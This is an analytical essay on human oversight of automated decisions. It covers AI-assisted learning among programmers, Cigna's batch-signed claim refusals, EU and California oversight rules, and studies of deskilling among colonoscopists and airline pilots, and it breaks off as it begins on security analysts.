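*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 developers who had more than a year of Python experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

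The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. They were not significantly faster, because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, although a difference of 4.15 points is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code, perhaps because both groups had done plenty of it. A reviewer needs both skills, but one who can follow code and can't see why it fails will miss important faults.

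The experiment measured failure to gain a new skill, not loss of an existing one. It tested people right after about half an hour of work that they had been told to finish as fast as possible. It does not show whether the gap would last for months, or how many faults the same people would miss in a real pull request. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than the chat assistant they tested, because using an agent takes less thought.

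How developers used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores a great deal. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

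Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who benefited had mainly asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they had to work without it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

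## Doctors and officials who must sign automated decisions

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, signed refusals of payment too quickly to have read the claims, according to an investigation that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published in March 2023. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

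Cigna's software compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for particular illnesses, and picked out the mismatches. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent the mismatches to its medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims. They signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds" to sign 50 at a time.

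At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take doctors about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. At the faster rate, a batch of 50 would take a minute on average. If signing the batch took 10 seconds, the doctor had 50 seconds left to read the claims, which might be enough for one.

The medical directors were competent to judge medical need, and a refusal required their signature, but they lacked time and information. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims did not even give the patient's gender. The review therefore involved very little attention and almost no judgement.

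PxDx differs from hospital drug alerts, which staff may read at first and later learn to ignore. Nothing in the investigation suggests that Cigna's doctors read the claims at first and then stopped because of fatigue. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared the cases.

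Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the refusals were wrong. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that a doctor had ordered for Nick van Terheyden, a patient with bone pain. The test confirmed a lack of vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor looked at his records and upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. More time might not have corrected this mistake, since the second doctor repeated it even after looking at the records.

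Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. On 300,000 refusals, that would be 15,000 appeals and would leave 285,000 refusals that nobody looked at again. A congressional letter to Cigna, also reported by ProPublica, cited an overturn rate of about 80% for refusals to authorise treatment in advance. That rate may not apply to PxDx, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

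### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It defended the review process in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in a lawsuit over the system. Cigna said that medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and approve a refusal only if they agree with it. It said they can work efficiently because the coverage policies already take the medical research into account. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

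This reply is partly reasonable. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, the doctor has little to decide and can sign quickly, but the signature then adds no medical judgement. Doctors need to use judgement when something about the patient justifies an exception, and the procedure and diagnosis code may not reveal it.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six named plaintiffs from the case. He let other claims proceed because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The remaining plaintiffs argue that Cigna broke its duty to members by refusing insurance claims without having a doctor decide each one,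 and that it violated California's unfair competition law.

In late August 2026 the question of how closely the doctors reviewed the claims was still undecided. On 12 August both sides had agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to drop one more plaintiff, leaving two, only one of whom still has a claim under the unfair competition law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' brief asking the court to treat the case as a class action, and an earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

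### What the rules require of the reviewer

Several laws require a person to take part in these decisions, but their requirements differ. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In California, the patients suing Cigna rely on a section of the Health and Safety Code that they read as requiring licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary.

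| Rule | Presence | Competence | Time | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| AI Act Article 14 | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| California's law, as the patients read it | Yes | Medical licence | Implied | Yes |

Article 22 is easy to get around if read literally. Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that any nominal human involvement means a decision is no longer "solely" automated, so the rule may encourage organisations to have someone rubber-stamp decisions. European regulators tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and with criteria like the ICO's. A process like the one ProPublica described would satisfy the literal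 wording of Article 22 but not the guidance.

The GDPR also gives people a right to human intervention after some automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that intervention. Green adds that people have to ask for it after the decision has harmed them, and many don't know how.

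Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to stay alert to automation bias, according to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *The oversight paradox* argues that these duties are unlikely to be enough, because a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene but not that they can tell when they should. Warning people about automation bias may not help much either. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

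The central question in the dispute over California's law is whether signing a refusal counts as deciding the claim. Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, referred ProPublica to a California regulation that requires insurers to investigate claims in a "thorough, fair and objective" way. He found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds would comply. The word "thorough" implies enough time to investigate, but how much time is enough is open to argument.

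As their supporters and critics describe them, none of these rules sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. An organisation can therefore appoint a competent reviewer with full authority and still send that person more decisions than anyone could read.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green argues that even stricter rules would fail. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He then compared what these policies expect of people with research on what people can do.

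Some reviewers trust the machine too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Others make decisions worse by overruling it. American judges often rejected algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

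Green cites studies in which explaining the algorithm, a common remedy, made people more likely to trust wrong recommendations. In another study, people were less able to find and correct a model's errors when the model was transparent.

Green also argues that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about its accuracy and fairness, but allowed it as long as judges used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the concerns about its accuracy still apply.

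Regulators sometimes treat a reviewer's constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are in effect automated. Green replies that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the government should improve it or stop using it. Agreement is also as hard to interpret as overrides of drug alerts. For example, the EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a domestic violence risk assessment system, in 95% of cases.

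Green's evidence shows convincingly that adding a person does not guarantee better decisions, but it is less convincing as proof that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. Much of it comes from prediction experiments, which count an override as harmful if it makes the prediction less accurate. Judges have to weigh more than risk, as Green acknowledges, so some of their less accurate overrides may have been defensible, though racial disparities are much harder to defend. He also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff caught many of the tool's errors. The Swedish screening trial suggests that reviewers can work well alongside an algorithm.

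Green himself calls it an open question how much human oversight could improve. He would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then to submit the justification for public review and approval. This would be sensible even if some reviewers perform well, because the agency would have to show that its own reviewers do.

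### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who has no real control may still be blamed when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can misattribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

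Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the chief said facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

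The investigators had some control, since they could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. Elish's concept is most useful as a reminder to ask who else had control and what they controlled. She developed it from case studies of prominent accidents, which can show that operators take the blame for others' decisions but not how often this happens.

Company executives had designed and approved Cigna's process, but the medical directors' names appeared on the refusal letters. Signing for a machine's decisions exposed these doctors to public criticism when ProPublica named three of them and reported how many refusals each had signed. The lawsuits, however, are against the companies, and the doctors' signatures have not so far shielded Cigna from having to defend the system in court.

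### Reasons for review other than catching errors

A reviewer who rarely catches errors may still be worth paying for if review has other purposes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that people can have several roles in automated decisions. Some are corrective, such as fixing mistakes or adapting a general rule to an unusual situation. A person may also act as a backup when a system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or be accountable for it. *Humans in the Loop* therefore asks lawmakers to be clear about why they want a person involved before they write the rule.

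Dignity can require a human decision even if a machine would be equally accurate. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that courts and other bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who understands what is at stake, such as losing benefits they depend on. The person who hears the case should also decide it. This is a reason to review every case, as the ICO wants.

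Requiring human review for the sake of dignity or accountability does not justify signing a batch of decisions unread. A patient whose claim nobody has read has not had a hearing, even if someone signed the letter. It is also only fair to hold reviewers accountable if they had enough control over the decision. Review can serve these two purposes while correcting fewer errors than safety would require, but the reviewer still has to pay attention.

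A patient who appeals can supply information that the software never had, and the reviewer sees only the contested cases. Cigna says its medical directors would reverse a refusal if the patient or doctor showed on appeal that the care was necessary. But an appeal helps only people who make one, and former Cigna employees told ProPublica that many patients pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing.

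Requiring a doctor's review can also protect patients by making refusals expensive. Former executives said the usual review, by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal. For cheap claims, Muney said, it cost Cigna less to pay the bill. Before 2014, for example, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It expected adding the test to PxDx to produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than the usual review could cost.

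The old requirement therefore limited refusals even if the doctors almost never disagreed with one. Batch signing kept the doctor in the process but removed most of the cost of review, and so removed the protection that cost had provided. A 1.2-second review is not a medical judgement. Cigna would answer that the old arrangement also paid for unnecessary tests at the expense of everyone who buys insurance, which is a fair objection to paying every small claim.

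### The EDPS's conditions

Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers stop "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and regulate the whole system of people and machines. Their proposal draws on human factors engineering, the study of how to design work around what people can do. The EDPS makes detailed suggestions of this kind in its 2025 paper, while stressing that it is not interpreting the law. The paper starts from the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues and holds organisations, rather than individual reviewers, responsible for meeting them.

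One suggestion is to give reviewers more time for harder decisions. Checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence. Reviewers also need decent working conditions. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderators who must judge violent or abusive material within seconds, often without mental health support.

Training should include examples of the system's failures, because research has found that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. When there is time, reviewers can record their own decision before they see the system's. For important decisions, the EDPS suggests a second reviewer, who can either check the first decision or decide without knowing what it was. Not knowing the first decision prevents it from influencing the second reviewer. However, a second reviewer doubles the work, so this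 is practical only for a limited number of cases.

If an organisation has too many decisions to review each one, the EDPS accepts that it may check a sample, looking more closely at risky or uncertain decisions. Like the ICO, the EDPS worries about people whose cases nobody checks, and it adds that sampling usually finds errors only after they have done harm. But having a person review every decision is no better for the people affected if each review lasts 1.2 seconds. The EDPS also wants regular external audits of whether reviewers can and do correct the system.

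Even these measures may fail if the organisation rewards the wrong result. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients reported and produced debt notices where they differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices. According to the EDPS, they in theory had the power and understanding to overrule the software, but many processed notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded the number issued.

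Reviewers can be under pressure even without a target. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had told them to. An insurer's medical directors are in a similar position, because they work for the company that saves money when they sign a refusal.

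## Loss of skill in colonoscopists and airline pilots

Giving reviewers more time and authority helps only if they can still tell a good decision from a bad one. An insurance doctor who treated patients for twenty years can probably do so at first, but may lose the ability after ten years of checking a computer's decisions.

A person checking a machine's answer only has to judge whether it looks acceptable. They don't practise the other parts of the task, such as searching, deciding where to look next and committing to an answer. This is why Bainbridge expected monitoring to erode operators' skills. But checking could also improve a skill, because a machine that shows people what they overlooked gives them feedback they might never otherwise get.

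To find out which happens, researchers have to measure how people perform without the machine, both before they start using it and after a period of use. Results with the machine on are little help, because it may make up for lost skill. Ideally, researchers also track a comparison group that never used the machine, since the work itself may change in the meantime. Even then, a worse result may not mean lost skill, because people who are used to prompts may search less carefully on a day without them and recover as soon as they notice.

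Colonoscopy has come closest to providing such a test. An endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

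### Four Polish clinics before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the unassisted work of 19 endoscopists before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in the profession. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, as part of a randomised trial. The main analysis used only examinations without AI and left out the first 100 at each clinic after the software arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

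The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The trial assigned days, rather than doctors, to AI or no AI. This is therefore a before-and-after comparison, and anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

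The adenoma detection rate may have fallen because fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The rate is the share of all patients in whom doctors found an adenoma. Nobody knows how many other patients had adenomas that the doctors missed, so the doctors' hit rate, the share of patients with adenomas in whom they found one, is also unknown. Suppose that 40% of patients had adenomas before AI arrived. The hit rate would then have been 71%, and it would have fallen to 56% if the share of patients with adenomas stayed the same. But the detection rate would have fallen by the same amount if the hit rate stayed at 71% and only 32% of the later patients had adenomas.

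Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the software's arrival. The clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. But the total workload may have risen less than the number of examinations in the study, because the extra examinations partly replaced screening. A change in who came for examination seems at least as likely to be a problem. The study adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, but the clinics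 had no recorded reason for 37% of the examinations.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study does not make clear whether every patient in the later unassisted group was assigned to it at random. The study also lacks withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. Shorter inspections would point to haste or lower effort, while a lower detection rate with no change in inspection time would look more like lost skill.

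The fall was also uneven. These are the unassisted rates at each clinic, partly reconstructed from the study's totals:

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Without Clinic 3, the overall fall would have been 4.5 points, from 24.7% to 20.2%, and chance could explain a difference of that size. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concluded that the best performers may be at the greatest risk of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, regression to the mean. A clinic that does unusually well for three months will tend to be closer to average in the next three, with or without AI. This could explain why the best clinics fell furthest,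 but not why the average fell.

### What happened on the days with AI

The results with AI are evidence against the explanation that the Polish doctors kept their skill and merely searched less carefully when the software was off. In a randomised trial elsewhere, the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. Doctors who had kept their skill should therefore have found adenomas in about 34% of examinations with AI, up from their original 28.4%. They found them in only 25.3% (186 of 734), which is much closer to the 27% expected from a 20% rise on their new unassisted rate of 22.4%.

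Whatever lowered detection therefore seems to have also affected the days when AI was used. Lost skill could explain this, but so could different patients or a busier clinic. The inference that AI days were affected is weaker if the software adds little to detection in everyday use, as many observational studies have found.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that other trials of AI would have exaggerated its benefit if the doctors in them had become worse at working unassisted. In their own study, a researcher who looked only at the later three months would credit the software with raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though both figures were below the rate before the software was introduced. Zhou considers the claim about other trials hard to support without knowing, for each trial, whether the doctors in the unassisted group had been using AI.

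The fall does not appear to extend to the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, in fewer examinations. Siddique attributes this to cancers and large growths being easier to see. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest loss, but they suggest that most of the missing adenomas were small.

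### Three phases in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers expected the doctors to learn from the AI and still find more growths once it was gone.

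The study ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and analysed 5,013 examinations. Six of the doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) 5 millimetres or more across, rather than counting adenomas. This measure needs no laboratory report, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

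Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so there was no clear loss. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it.

Most of the gain that the less experienced doctors appear to have kept comes from changes in which doctors did the examinations and which patients they saw. Three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, and they were among those with lower detection rates. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The last phase also had fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom these doctors seldom found polyps. Applying the doctors' average detection rate for each type of patient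 to the two groups suggests that this shift alone would have raised detection by about three percentage points, which could have hidden a modest loss of skill.

The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the doctors in Poland, and their mix of patients changed less. However, they did not find more polyps while they had AI, so they may have taken little notice of it, in which case they could not have lost much skill by relying on it.

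Interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists make this plausible. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, found that early-career doctors often responded to every mark on the screen, while mid-career doctors searched for themselves and used the software as a backup. Most of the late-career doctors stopped using it, saying that it rarely showed them anything important and that the false alarms were distracting. Barkun and colleagues cite studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them very brief. The software may therefore cause alert fatigue in the same doctors whose loss of skill researchers are trying to measure.

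Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each experience group, which they believed would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, an 80% chance requires about 1,370 examinations per phase, and 688 gives only about a 50% chance. The experienced group ended up with more than 1,000 examinations per phase, enough for a roughly 90% chance of detecting a 6-point fall like the Polish one, but about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 3-point fall.

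### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023. One Japanese centre installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the study compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without, matched so that the patients were similar.

The researchers divided the doctors by whether their detection rate before AI had been above or below 25%, then tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether results are getting better or worse. In rooms without AI, the better group improved over the three years and the weaker group showed no significant change.

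An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong because the study had no comparison group of doctors without access to the software. Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons other than AI, and this ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The editorial notes that the study covered a single centre and that some of the software's developers were on the research team. It also misdescribes the Polish study, saying that the fall was largest among less experienced endoscopists when all 19 were experienced.

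Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different worry, that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese doctors had found significantly more advanced growths in examinations without AI, including more than twice the rate of invasive cancer.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team gave the rates of adenomas with severe abnormalities as 4.6% without AI (79 adenomas) and 3.0% with it (72), and the rates of invasive cancer as 1.8% (31 cancers) and 0.7% (16). Dividing these counts by the 2,356 patients in each group does not produce those percentages. They would fit if they were shares of all the growths found, but the comparison would then be misleading, because finding more small growths with AI would lower the share that were dangerous.

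Per patient, severe adenomas were about equally common in the two groups (3.4% and 3.1%). The difference in cancers, nearly two to one, is harder to dismiss. The Japanese team argued that these were large growths, averaging about 20 millimetres, which doctors would be unlikely to miss with or without AI. They added that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching had not captured. This explanation is reasonable, but the study cannot confirm it. The distraction that Henry and East describe would in any case be a problem while the software is on, not a loss of skill. The reply was more cautious than the editorial about deskilling itself, and described the studies so far as too different from one another for a definite conclusion.

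### How far the studies disagree

The Polish and Norwegian results sound contradictory, but the two studies measured different things at different times:

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted work measured | While AI was in use on other days | After AI had gone |
| Counted as a find | Adenoma of any size | Polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
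| Unassisted examinations, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| AI-assisted examinations per doctor | About 39 | About 181 |
| Detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference, because deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors averaged about 174 examinations each in the last phase. If they performed worse in the first twenty and then recovered, their average performance would barely change.

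What a study measures could matter just as much. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, a study that counts only growths of 5 millimetres or more would not have detected the same problem in Norway.

The amount of exposure suggests the opposite, because the Norwegian doctors used AI in far more examinations. The Polish doctors also used it in some examinations that the analysis left out. Still, if a few dozen examinations were enough to cause a 6-point fall, nearly 200 should have had some detectable effect, unless the Norwegian doctors ignored the software or recovered quickly. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thought their habits might have changed instead.

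Chance could explain the difference between the two estimates (*p* is about 0.07). Any odds ratio from 0.76 to 0.89 lies within both confidence intervals. For a doctor who starts at about 28%, that is a loss of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with a small loss of skill in both countries, but also with no loss in Norway and a fall in Poland that had nothing to do with skill. A large and lasting loss after a few months of using AI looks unlikely.

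We can infer little from this evidence about a doctor who has used AI for every examination for ten years. The strongest test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then switch off the software for everyone and compare the two groups' performance on similar patients. Budzyń and colleagues call for a related design, a randomised crossover trial.

### Pilots who monitor

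Airline pilots have had much longer to lose their skills, because autopilots and flight computers took over most of the flying decades ago. On a long flight, the crew mainly monitors these systems.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with different amounts of automation, while the researchers graded them and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised these skills.

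The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was or what the next navigational step should be. The pilots also had trouble recognising instrument failures. Those whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The second result is more worrying for people who review a machine's work. Noticing a failed instrument is much closer to reviewing than steering is, because the pilot has to know what the readings should be and see that they are wrong. The link with mind-wandering suggests that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep more of this ability, although pilots who were less capable to begin with may also have found the flight harder to follow. Casner and colleagues had not measured the same pilots earlier, so they could not show how much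 skill any of them had lost.

Airline pilots' hand-flying can also suffer from lack of practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots with different amounts of recent manual practice. Long-haul crews make far fewer landings than short-haul crews, so they have fewer chances to fly by hand. In a simulator, the pilots flew a landing approach manually from basic instrument readings, and those with less recent practice followed the correct path less precisely.

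This result need not contradict Casner and colleagues, because a pilot can become less precise and still fly acceptably. Long-haul and short-haul crews also fly different aircraft and work different hours, so practice may not account for the whole difference. Both this study and the one by Casner and colleagues compared pilots at one point in time and did not follow them as their practice declined.

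### From pilots and endoscopists to reviewers

Endoscopists and pilots do more than review a machine's output. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and searches the bowel, and can find growths the software has not marked. A pilot must be able to take over and fly. Someone who signs computer-proposed refusals or approves an agent's commands may do none of the underlying work, so they could lose more skill than an endoscopist, who still practises most of the task.

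Reviewers could need less unassisted skill than colonoscopists or pilots do. A programmer can see that a complicated command would delete a database without remembering how to write it. The evidence from colonoscopy and aviation is therefore indirect. It gives reasons to test reviewers' unassisted skill, but it does not show how fast that skill will fade.

### Practising without the machine

Aviation's main remedy is practice. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, issued a safety alert called *Manual Flight Operations* after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The agency encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when their workload is low, and to emphasise manual flying in training. Airlines do not have to follow safety alerts of this kind.

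Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the type of practice matters. A pilot who flies by hand on a clear day, with the map display on and the flight computer supplying each step, practises manual control, the skill that had held up best. To maintain their navigation and fault-finding skills, pilots would have to switch off those aids too, which is safer in a simulator than with passengers aboard.

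Doctors have proposed something similar in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and concentrate on other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods with the software off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI.

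In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have sessions with the AI turned off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when the software was on, and they worry that doctors will wait for its marks instead of searching systematically.

The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that regular work without AI is enough to preserve skill. After the software arrived, its doctors still worked without it in 47% of the examinations analysed. Either this practice failed to prevent a loss of skill caused by AI, or something else probably caused the fall in detection. Detection held steady at the Japanese centre, which also had AI in only half of its rooms. But no study has compared doctors who had scheduled unassisted practice with doctors who used AI all the time.

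Ordinary unassisted work is also limited as practice because it gives doctors no feedback about what they missed. A simulator or a set of recorded examinations with known growths can show them their mistakes. Either can also include rare problems, and nobody is harmed if the doctor overlooks one.

Practising without the machine on real patients may leave them worse off, because they go without whatever benefit it provides. In colonoscopy that benefit is uncertain. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against detection software because the evidence that it prevents cancer was too weak. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues also noted that many observational studies had found no benefit, and described their own results as a way to generate hypotheses. The case for practising in simulation is stronger if a machine clearly outperforms people.

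Separate audits of unassisted work are easier to arrange than practice without AI, but they detect a decline more reliably in a group than in one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unassisted examinations from before AI was introduced and another 820 from after. The doctors in the Polish study averaged 42 unassisted examinations before and 34 after.

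## Security analysts who must close every alert

Reviewers who keep their skills may still burn out and leave. This has long worried managers of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks.

Monitoring tools flag suspicious events, such as a laptop contacting an address linked to malware. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system combines their output with other records and raises alerts. Junior analysts decide whether each alert is a real threat, often by following a written procedure called a playbook. Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* how the analysts pass serious cases to incident responders, who investigate in depth. Threat hunters look for attacks that no alert has revealed.

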